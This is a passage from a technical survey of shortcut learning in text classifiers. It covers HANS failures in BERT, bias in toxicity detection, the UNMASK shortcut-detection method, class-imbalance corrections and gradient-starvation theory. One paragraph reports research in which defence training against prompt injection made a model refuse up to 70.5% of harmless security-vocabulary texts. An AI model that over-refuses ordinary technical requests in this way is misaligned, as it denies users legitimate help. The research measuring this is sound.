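A single training run may give a misleading picture of a failure region. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pretrained model and the same examples, and the runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

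| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of lexical overlap) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The 100 models behaved almost identically on MultiNLI. Pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and there were 526 examples that all 100 got wrong. Ordinary test accuracy could not have predicted which models would handle a swapped subject and object.

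All 100 models did badly on non-entailed subsequence pairs, and none got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right. The training data seem to have made some failures nearly certain, while other failures varied by chance from model to model.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss function has many low points that fit the training data about equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a training run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models, summarised in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It found that models that relied on word overlap and models that used syntax lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

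### Toxicity classifiers and harmless text

In toxicity detection, the best-known failure region consists of harmless comments that mention a group of people. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examines a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements containing the word. As in SNLI, the labels could all be correct, but the data had too few ordinary uses of the word.

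Labels can be biased against a dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. If similar annotators label the test set, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will be marked correct.

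Disagreement among annotators makes such errors hard to define. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) trained separate toxicity classifiers on men's and women's ratings of Wikipedia comments. Whether trained on men's or women's ratings, the classifiers found 46–47% of the comments that male raters considered toxic, but only 42–43% of those that female raters considered toxic. This shows that a classifier's measured error rate depends on whose labels it is compared with, though the study compared raters only by gender and so provides no direct evidence about dialect.

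The 59% accuracy that Ravuru and Srivastava reported for BERT's worst group in CivilComments is its accuracy on toxic comments that mention Christians. Low worst-group accuracy on this dataset can therefore mean that a model misses abuse rather than that it flags harmless comments.

The same study also provides evidence that identity terms push the classifier towards "toxic". When the researchers had a language model rewrite comments to remove such terms while keeping the label the same, BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by an average of 43 percentage points for religious terms, 49 for terms about sexual orientation and 52 for names of ethnic, religious or racial groups. These figures overstate the effect of the terms because the rewriting also removed other suspicious patterns, including insults. But all three types of term passed a stricter test in which the rewriting removed one pattern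 and kept the others.

Newer safety training can produce false alarms too. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied language models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. They collected 61 harmless technical texts that use security vocabulary, such as advice to "override timeout settings". Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, refused none of them before the training, 70.5% after one kind of defence training, and 24.6% after another.

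Li and Zhao attribute the refusals to trigger words that were common in the attacks used for training. This is plausible, but their reported comparison doesn't include matching texts without those words, so the vocabulary may not be the only cause. The problem is avoidable. Li and Zhao report a false refusal rate of only 0.2% for a defended model from Meta, although this figure isn't directly comparable because it can't be a share of 61 texts. The models are general-purpose ones that can refuse a request, and a separate filter might behave differently.

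### From a correlation to a shortcut

A correlation between a feature and a label in the training data shows that a model could have learned to rely on that feature. The model may rely on another feature that usually occurs with it, or the pattern may be too rare to have much influence on training. Errors on bias-conflicting examples, where the correlation doesn't hold, are better evidence that the model relies on the feature. An invariance test, which removes the feature without changing the correct label, is more direct.

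Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates every step from finding suspicious patterns to testing whether a model uses them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI.

GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One line checks whether the number of shared words is more than half the length of the shorter sentence. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each line of code against the description of its pattern. Of the 625 proposals, 172 remained after these checks and the removal of near-duplicates.

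The next stage tests whether each pattern predicts a label. It measures the link with an odds ratio, where the odds of a label are its probability divided by the probability of any other label. About 53% of the examples with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, which implies about 28% for the rest, since the classes are balanced. The odds ratio is therefore about

$$\frac{0.53/0.47}{0.28/0.72}\approx 2.9$$

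UNMASK accepts a pattern only if it has an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and passes a significance test corrected for the number of patterns tested. The pattern must pass again on a separate 30% of the examples, which guards against chance findings. UNMASK then merges patterns that often occur together and keeps the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

The third stage tests how the trained model behaves on bias-conflicting examples. For negation, these are examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the model predicts "contradiction" more often for them than for examples without a negation word, the pattern goes on to the final test. All ten patterns passed this stage for both models.

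For the final test, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. UNMASK then calculates the average change in the model's probability for the suspected label $y$:

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[p(y\mid x_j^{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x_j)\right]$$

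The pattern counts as a verified shortcut if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

In one example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis is that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". In the edited hypothesis, the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". This still contradicts the premise and expresses a negation, but without using any word on UNMASK's list. The test therefore measures dependence on particular words more than on negation in general.

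### What the edits confirmed

UNMASK verified nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa, and it verified the same ones in all three training runs of each model.

| Pattern | Suspected label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Verified in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
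| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
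| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The two patterns with the highest odds ratios are among the four that failed in at least one model. The three overlap patterns had the largest effects, although their odds ratios were much lower. Ranking the patterns by odds ratio would therefore have been a poor way to predict which ones these models use.

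The negative results are less certain than the positive ones. The pattern that failed in both models had only 27 usable edits, because it occurs in 1% of contradictions. With so few, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The pattern's average change was also similar to that of some patterns that passed. The models may therefore use this pattern even though the test did not verify it.

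The positive results depend on the edits keeping the label the same. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 did, including 45 of the 50 from MultiNLI. The five MultiNLI failures were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", but a model should become less confident in "contradiction" when an edit weakens the contradiction. If one edit in ten did this and lowered the model's probability by 50 points, the average would fall by five points even if the model used no shortcut. That could explain much of the smaller effects in the table, but not the larger ones for word overlap.

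Sentiment classification served as a comparison. UNMASK found ten patterns strongly linked to the label in each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and none passed. The average change in BERT's probability was less than one percentage point.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express what the classifier should detect. But the edited review still had to be positive, so other words could support the same prediction, and the result doesn't show that BERT ignores "excellent". They also count insults such as "idiot" as a spurious pattern in toxicity detection, though insults are arguably as much a part of toxicity as praise is of positive sentiment. Removing insults had the largest effect of all, about 67 points in BERT.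 UNMASK can test whether a model depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the model should depend on it.

UNMASK can only find shortcuts that can be expressed as a rule Python can check, which excludes most differences of topic and style, such as the difference between formal and casual writing in the beer reviews. It also does not detect unequal class sizes.

### Using the patterns to reduce errors

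Ravuru and Srivastava used the verified patterns to retrain the models. Their best method for MultiNLI trained the main model alongside a simple one that saw only the patterns, so that the main model gained less from learning them. The method also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's overall accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

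Most of BERT's improvement came from non-entailed overlap pairs, where average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%. The size of this gain is uncertain. The 55.5% average covers only three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, and the best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models reached 55% on the same kind of pairs without the treatment.

On CivilComments, the best method was instead to retrain only the last layer on groups defined by UNMASK's patterns. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. UNMASK's patterns recovered six of the dataset's eight identity categories without those labels.

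Results depended on the retraining method as well as the patterns. When the researchers trained BERT alongside a pattern-only model, UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, while a simple list of words strongly linked to toxicity gave 69.3%. For all eight identities, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones, compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding patterns. Whether fewer false alarms justify missing more abuse depends on what the classifier is for, and can't be judged from worst-group accuracy alone.

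Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers and help to train it. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the part about staying on topic, answers longer than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the mathematics part, answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being preferred. The highest odds ratio, 161, was for refusals of requests involving personal information.

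These are correlations in the benchmark, and the researchers did not test any reward model on edited answers. Some may reflect good judgement by the people who chose the answers, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often correct. To find out whether a reward model favours refusals as such, researchers would need to test it on requests where refusing is wrong.

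## What does an unequal class balance do on its own?

The shortcuts described so far depend on a feature that predicts the label in the training data. A classifier can also develop a failure region without such a feature, because one class is rare. Class imbalance is easier to analyse than a feature-label correlation because it shifts the prediction for every text by the same amount.

### How class shares enter the odds

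Suppose that 5% of the comments used to train a moderation classifier are toxic (the positive class) and 95% are harmless. For a comment $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid +)}{P(x\mid -)}\times\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}$$

The left side is the odds that the comment is toxic. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely this text is among toxic comments than among harmless ones. The second is the ratio of the class shares, here 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. ERM pushes the model towards the odds in the training data, so the model's predictions include the second factor.

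If 5% of comments are toxic, a comment that is ten times as likely under the toxic class as under the harmless class has odds of 10/19 of being toxic, or a probability of about 34%, and the classifier labels it harmless. If the classes were equally common, its odds would be 10 and its probability about 91%.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability of "toxic", 5% toxic | Probability of "toxic", 50% toxic |
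|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 91% |
| 19 | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 72% | 98% |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the class shares change from $\pi$ in training to $\pi'$ in use, and the texts within each class stay the same, then

$$\text{new log-odds}=\text{old log-odds}+\ln\frac{\pi'_+}{\pi'_-}-\ln\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}$$

Raising the share of toxic comments in the training data from 5% to 50% adds ln 19 ≈ 2.94 to every comment's log-odds of being toxic. A developer can get the same decisions without retraining by lowering the threshold for "toxic" from a probability of 50% to 5%.

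### Rare-class texts with moderate evidence

With the training class shares, the classifier calls a comment toxic only if its likelihood ratio is above 19, but with equal shares the ratio only has to be above 1. Toxic comments with ratios between 1 and 19 form the failure region. An explicit threat might have a ratio above 19, while a sneer might not. The classifier labels toxic comments with a ratio below 1 as non-toxic under either set of shares.

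Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) tested this on artificial data in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. They drew points from two overlapping round clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the points in the positive class. If each cloud has a variance of one in every direction, the expected results for 10,000 points are as follows.

| Decision rule | Positives found (of 500) | Negatives wrongly flagged (of 9,500) | Accuracy |
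|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 323 | 67 | 97.6% |
| Log-odds raised by 2.94 | 461 | 747 | 92.1% |

The uncorrected rule misses 35% of the positives, yet it is the best possible rule if the class shares stay the same and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The correction makes sense when the shares will change, or when missing a positive is worse than a false alarm. Menon and colleagues measure success by balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes. The correction lowers it from about 18% to 8% in this calculation.

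The same correction has no effect on the skewed beer reviews, because positive and negative reviews are equally common and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. In these reviews, casual style has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of "positive". A single constant cannot cancel the effect of style, because the classifier would have to shift casual reviews by 2.94 towards "negative" and formal reviews by 2.94 towards "positive".

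### What a constant shift cannot repair

The correction assumes that the model has estimated the likelihood ratio correctly. Suppose only five of the 500 toxic training comments are veiled threats without any insults. The model might give such threats a likelihood ratio of 0.2 when the true value is 20. Correcting for the class shares raises their probability of being toxic to just 17%, so the classifier still labels them harmless. Lowering the threshold further would catch them, but it would also flag every harmless comment with the same score.

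The number of examples in a class matters as well as the class ratio. In *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment on recognising names in text, where the common classes had thousands of examples. The model needed at least 25 examples of a class to predict it at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. These thresholds may differ for other tasks and models.

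Even when the rare class has enough examples, the class shares in the training data may be the wrong ones to correct for. A network's probabilities are often too extreme, so Menon and colleagues multiply the correction by an adjustable factor. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead averages a model's predictions over the data to estimate the class shares implicit in them. On two image benchmarks, correcting for these shares raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

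### Four ways to correct for class shares

**Threshold shifting** changes the decision rule after training, as above. **Logit adjustment** extends it to any number of classes. A logit is the score a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. Menon and colleagues subtract $\tau\ln\pi_y$ from the logit of each class $y$, where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training data and $\tau$ is an adjustable factor. With two classes and $\tau=1$, this gives the same 2.94 shift.

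They also build the adjustment into training. With $f_y(x)$ as the logit and $\tau=1$, the loss becomes

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{\pi_y e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k \pi_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The class shares are now part of the formula, so the network doesn't need to include them in its logits. At test time the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

**Resampling** changes how often each class appears in training, by repeating examples from the rare class or discarding examples from the common one. **Loss weighting** multiplies the loss on each rare-class example, here by 19. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all four methods would lead to the same decisions.

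Real training sets are finite, and a large network may fit every example almost perfectly. The loss on each toxic comment is then close to zero, and remains small when multiplied by 19. Menon and colleagues therefore expect loss weighting to have minimal effect when a model can fully separate the training classes. Their own loss requires a rare class's score to exceed the others by a wider margin, which moves the boundary even when the model already classifies every training example correctly.

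Using two full corrections at once can overcorrect. In an image experiment from *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Adding class-balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

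Developers still use these methods with fine-tuned text models. *IndoBERT-Relevancy* (2026) describes an Indonesian classifier trained on 34.1% relevant and 65.9% irrelevant texts. Its developers gave errors on relevant texts about 2.5 times the weight, rather than the 1.9 that the class ratio alone would justify, because missing a relevant text is usually worse than including an irrelevant one. In the ideal case, a classifier trained with a weight of 2.5 accepts a text when its true probability of being relevant exceeds 1/3.5, or about 29%. For Chinese scholarly texts, *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026) adjusts only the rarer classes, and only when an index of overall imbalance is high enough.

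### How the methods compare on text

Henning and colleagues found that repeating examples from rare classes generally worked better than discarding examples from common ones in English and Korean text classification, although repetition can cause overfitting. Resampling and modified losses brought small to moderate gains. The studies they surveyed used different datasets and baselines, so the survey doesn't provide a reliable ranking of the methods.

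Yang and colleagues compared many of them under the same conditions. Two of their text datasets are especially useful together. In the first, a classifier predicts from clinical notes whether a patient died, and class imbalance is the only skew they identify. In the second, CivilComments, some identity groups are also much rarer than others. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the researchers had no group labels for training or for choosing between models.

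| Method | Clinical notes | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| Resampling by class | 82.6% | 61.0% |
| Loss weighting by class | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| Gentler weighting (square root) | 83.1% | 68.6% |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 83.8% | 58.3% |
| Wider margins for rare classes (LDAM) | 81.0% | 28.4% |
| Ordinary training, then a class-balanced output layer | 83.4% | 67.8% |

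A correction's good result on one imbalanced dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another. Every correction helped on the clinical notes, but the full-strength ones worsened results for the worst-performing group in CivilComments. LDAM, which sets each class's margin using only the class's size, did by far the worst on CivilComments. But Henning and colleagues report that on an artificially imbalanced set of IMDB film reviews, LDAM made far fewer errors on the rare class than resampling or reweighting did.

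The last method in the table trains the whole network on the original class mix, then retrains only the output layer on balanced classes. Henning and colleagues describe similar evidence from classifying relations between entities in text, where balancing the classes hurt while the network was learning its internal features but helped when only the classifier on top was retrained.

Fine-tuned language models also learn the class mix of their training data. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) compares two versions of a model fine-tuned on product reviews, one with the natural class mix and one with balanced classes, on other tasks. Balancing seemed to help with detecting toxicity, and the natural mix with film-review sentiment. Even a balanced training set builds in an assumption about how common the classes will be in use.

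### When balancing classes hurts a group

In CivilComments, correcting one skew can make another matter more. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the number of comments of each type. The lower half of this table shows how many of each would remain, on average, after discarding harmless comments at random until the classes were equal.

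| Training data | Harmless | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 17,784 | 16% |
| All data, no identity | 148,186 | 12,731 | 8% |
| Classes balanced, identity mentioned | 11,557 | 17,784 | 61% |
| Classes balanced, no identity | 18,958 | 12,731 | 40% |

Class balancing can raise the predicted probability of toxicity above the decision threshold for comments with a weak cue, without changing how strongly the cue correlates with toxicity. The odds of toxicity are 2.3 times as high when a comment mentions an identity, both before and after balancing. A classifier that used only this cue would label every comment harmless in the full data, but after balancing it would label every comment that mentions an identity as toxic.

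Yang and colleagues' averages fit this explanation. Under ordinary training, overall accuracy on CivilComments was 85.4%, while the average of the two class accuracies was 79.4%, so the model did better on the larger, harmless class. After loss weighting, the figures were 80.6% and 81.3%, so the model now did slightly worse on harmless comments than on toxic ones. Harmless comments that mention an identity are the most likely to have been newly misclassified.

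Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found a larger drop when they discarded data from the larger class to match the size of the smaller one, with worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falling from 61.3% to 51.2%. They suggest that random removal may leave too few examples of the worst group. But by their counts, about 11,600 harmless comments that mention an identity would remain, so scarcity is probably not the whole explanation. When they instead balanced all combinations of class and identity mention, worst-group accuracy rose to about 72%.

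Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, found that sampling the classes equally often without discarding data helped, raising worst-group accuracy to 67.5%. The results may differ largely because the teams chose their final models differently. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used validation data with group labels. When Yang and colleagues did the same, class-based loss weighting reached 69.9% instead of 59.3%, even though training still used no group labels.

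Discarding data is most dangerous when the larger class contains a small group. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 positive beer reviews, of which 300 are formal, and 1,000 negative ones. Cutting the positive reviews to 1,000 to balance the classes leaves about 33 formal ones. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed this problem in bird photographs, where the larger class was land birds and few of them appeared over water. In celebrity photographs, the smallest group, blond men, belonged to the smaller class, so cutting the larger class kept all of them and raised their share of the data. Worst-group accuracy improved.

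Balancing the classes while keeping all the data can stop helping if training runs too long. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for 20 passes, longer than usual. Worst-group accuracy eventually fell back to about the level of ordinary training, whether they sampled toxic comments more often or gave them more weight. They attribute this to overfitting, since there are nearly eight times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones and each toxic comment gets correspondingly more emphasis. Stopping training early reduced the problem.

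Their remedy combines the two kinds of resampling. They discarded harmless comments until there were three for every toxic one, then sampled the two classes equally often, so that each toxic comment appeared about three times as often as each harmless one. The combined method reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%. The researchers could choose the 3-to-1 ratio without group labels, by checking accuracy on the class the model handled worst.

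Differences of two or three points between balancing methods may come from tuning and chance. The three classes in MultiNLI are already almost equal, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had to discard only 309 of its 206,175 training examples to balance them. Worst-group accuracy was still 2.7 points lower than with ordinary training, and losing so few examples can hardly account for that.

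## Why does training settle on a shortcut when a better feature is available?

In the skewed beer reviews, style gives the right label 95% of the time. A classifier that identified the opinion in each review could label all 10,000 training reviews correctly and bring the average loss close to zero. ERM minimises that loss, yet it often produces a classifier that relies on style.

Training settles on a shortcut partly because the opinion in a review is not always clear. Suppose a review's wording favours "negative" by odds of 2 to 1, but its casual style favours "positive" by 19 to 1. For reviews from the same source as the training data, the best guess is "positive", at odds of 9.5 to 1. Using style to settle unclear cases therefore improves predictions, and it goes wrong only when the correlation between style and label changes.

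That can't explain cases in which the core feature determines every label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give the example of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. The hair is visible in the photograph, yet the trained classifiers also rely on gender. Most research on these harder cases uses images or simple linear models, and its explanations partly overlap.

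### Two features and one gradient step

A small invented example shows the basic mechanism. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features to get a score, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature always equals $y$. The shortcut equals $3y$ in 95% of the examples and $-3y$ in the other 5%. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, the margin $m$ (the score multiplied by $y$) is

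$$m_{\text{aligned}}=w_c+3w_s\qquad m_{\text{conflicting}}=w_c-3w_s$$

The classifier is right when the margin is positive. The loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, the usual cross-entropy loss. With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}\,y_i x_i$$

The fraction $1/(1+e^{m})$ measures how strongly an example influences the weight update. It is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example and close to 0 for one the classifier gets right with confidence.

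Both weights start at zero, so each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 0.5. The core weight rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the shortcut weight rises by 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. Aligned examples now have a margin of 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55. Bias-conflicting examples have a margin of 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, so after one step the classifier gets all of them wrong.

Training settles on the shortcut because the shortcut is larger. A larger feature gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger value, so the feature's size affects the output twice. For a shortcut of size $B$, the model misclassifies the conflicting examples after the first step whenever $B^2(2p-1)>1$. A bias strength above about 0.56 is enough when $B=3$, but no bias is strong enough when $B=1$. In a neural network, size corresponds to how readily the network can use a feature. *On the Foundations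 of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this availability and finds that it can outweigh how well a feature predicts the label.

Later steps correct the mistake slowly. After the first step, each aligned example pulls with a strength of only 0.01. The conflicting examples each pull at 0.97, nearly the maximum, but there are few of them. The core weight therefore rises by only 0.06 in the second step.

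| Steps | Core contributes | Shortcut contributes | Margin on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.05 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.70 | −3.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.28 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.05 | 1.48 | 4.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

The classifier takes 23 steps to classify the conflicting examples correctly. Even then it does not unlearn the shortcut, whose contribution levels off at $\tfrac12\ln 19\approx1.47$, where the many small gradients from aligned examples balance the few larger ones from conflicting examples. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, a shortcut slightly more than four times as strong as in training would still reverse the answer.

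This example explains why a classifier may learn the core feature late, but the classifier in it eventually labels all the training examples correctly. The failure lasts only if training stops early or there is some further complication.

### Statistical and geometric skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) distinguishes two ways a spurious correlation can affect a linear classifier whose core feature perfectly predicts the label. It calls the slow correction above a statistical skew. The paper proves that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's contribution shrinks no faster than $c/\ln t$, where $t is the training time and $c$ is a factor that grows with the bias strength and is zero without a spurious correlation.

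A geometric skew lasts even with unlimited training. When many sets of weights separate the training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves towards the direction of the max-margin classifier. This classifier's weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-feature example, this classifier ignores the shortcut completely.

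Real core features are messier. With handwritten digits and small photographs, the paper found that separating more examples takes a larger norm, perhaps because larger sets include harder examples. Suppose that separating the whole training set by the core features takes a norm of 10, while separating only the few conflicting examples takes a norm of 2. There are two ways to fit everything:

- Use only the core features, at a squared norm of 10² = 100.
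- Give a shortcut of size 1 a weight of 1, which gives every aligned example a margin of 1 but puts the conflicting ones at −1. Doubling the core weights that separate the conflicting examples brings them back to +1. The squared norm is 1² + 4² = 17.

The second solution has a much smaller norm, as long as its core weights don't push any aligned example toward the wrong class. If $r$ is the ratio of the smaller norm to the larger, the paper proves that the max-margin classifier gives a shortcut of size 1 a weight of at least $1-2\sqrt r$, which is 0.8 when $r=0.01$. A stronger bias leaves fewer conflicting examples, which lowers $r$ and raises the shortcut's weight.

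The researchers tested statistical skew separately by making two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifiers separate the data, so they add no geometric skew. Neural networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and photographs.

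### Simplicity bias

In a linear model, the core feature and the shortcut are equally simple. In text, their simplicity often differs, since spotting the word "nobody" is presumably easier than comparing two sentences. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

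In one experiment, networks were trained on artificial data with one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which could predict every label on its own. The networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 features together made essentially no difference. Similarly, networks trained on images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

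Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy. Networks still used only that feature, although each five-band feature was fully reliable. This is close to the original puzzle, and here the networks were less accurate than they could have been even on data like the training data.

The evidence comes from constructed datasets, in which researchers can define the features themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use such datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. For a feature of real text such as sarcasm, nobody has counted the straight pieces a decision boundary would need.

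Later theory covers a case closer to language, the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, in which the label depends on whether two binary features match and neither feature is informative alone. The four pizza sentences discussed earlier have this structure. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small neural network that could learn either an XOR pattern or a simple linear shortcut. The shortcut suppresses learning of the XOR pattern, and it always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

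When the shortcut is less strongly correlated with the label, the network may still learn the core feature eventually. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that stronger or simpler shortcuts slow the learning of core features, and that networks retain the shortcut even after fully learning the core feature. The two-feature example behaves the same way.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity helps explain which feature a network learns first, and gradient starvation is one explanation for why it may not learn the others afterwards. Once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, that example produces only a small gradient, so it contributes little to learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

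In the two-feature example, the shortcut slows the growth of the core weight, which takes 23 steps to pass 1.87 but would take seven without the shortcut.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a precise definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

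Making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second at the end of training. The paper proves this for two features of unequal strength when learning one affects learning the other. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its parameters.

One of its demonstrations uses points in a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network rely almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and standard regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

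Two papers use the same wide-network approximation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a network learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature is frequent and stronger. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut becomes more available to the network as its correlation with the label increases.

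Gradient starvation is most complete when the data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut. Any conflicting example that the network misclassifies still produces a large gradient, so starvation alone doesn't explain how the network can fit such examples without learning the core feature well.

### Small weights and disposable noise

Puli and colleagues found an explanation in a linear model. Their data had a perfect core feature of size 1, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of random noise. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 training examples, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on a reversed test set. The training loss was about a billionth, so stopping too early can't explain the failure.

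The model had used the noise to fit the conflicting examples. An invented case with one conflicting example and 300 noise features shows why this keeps the weights small:

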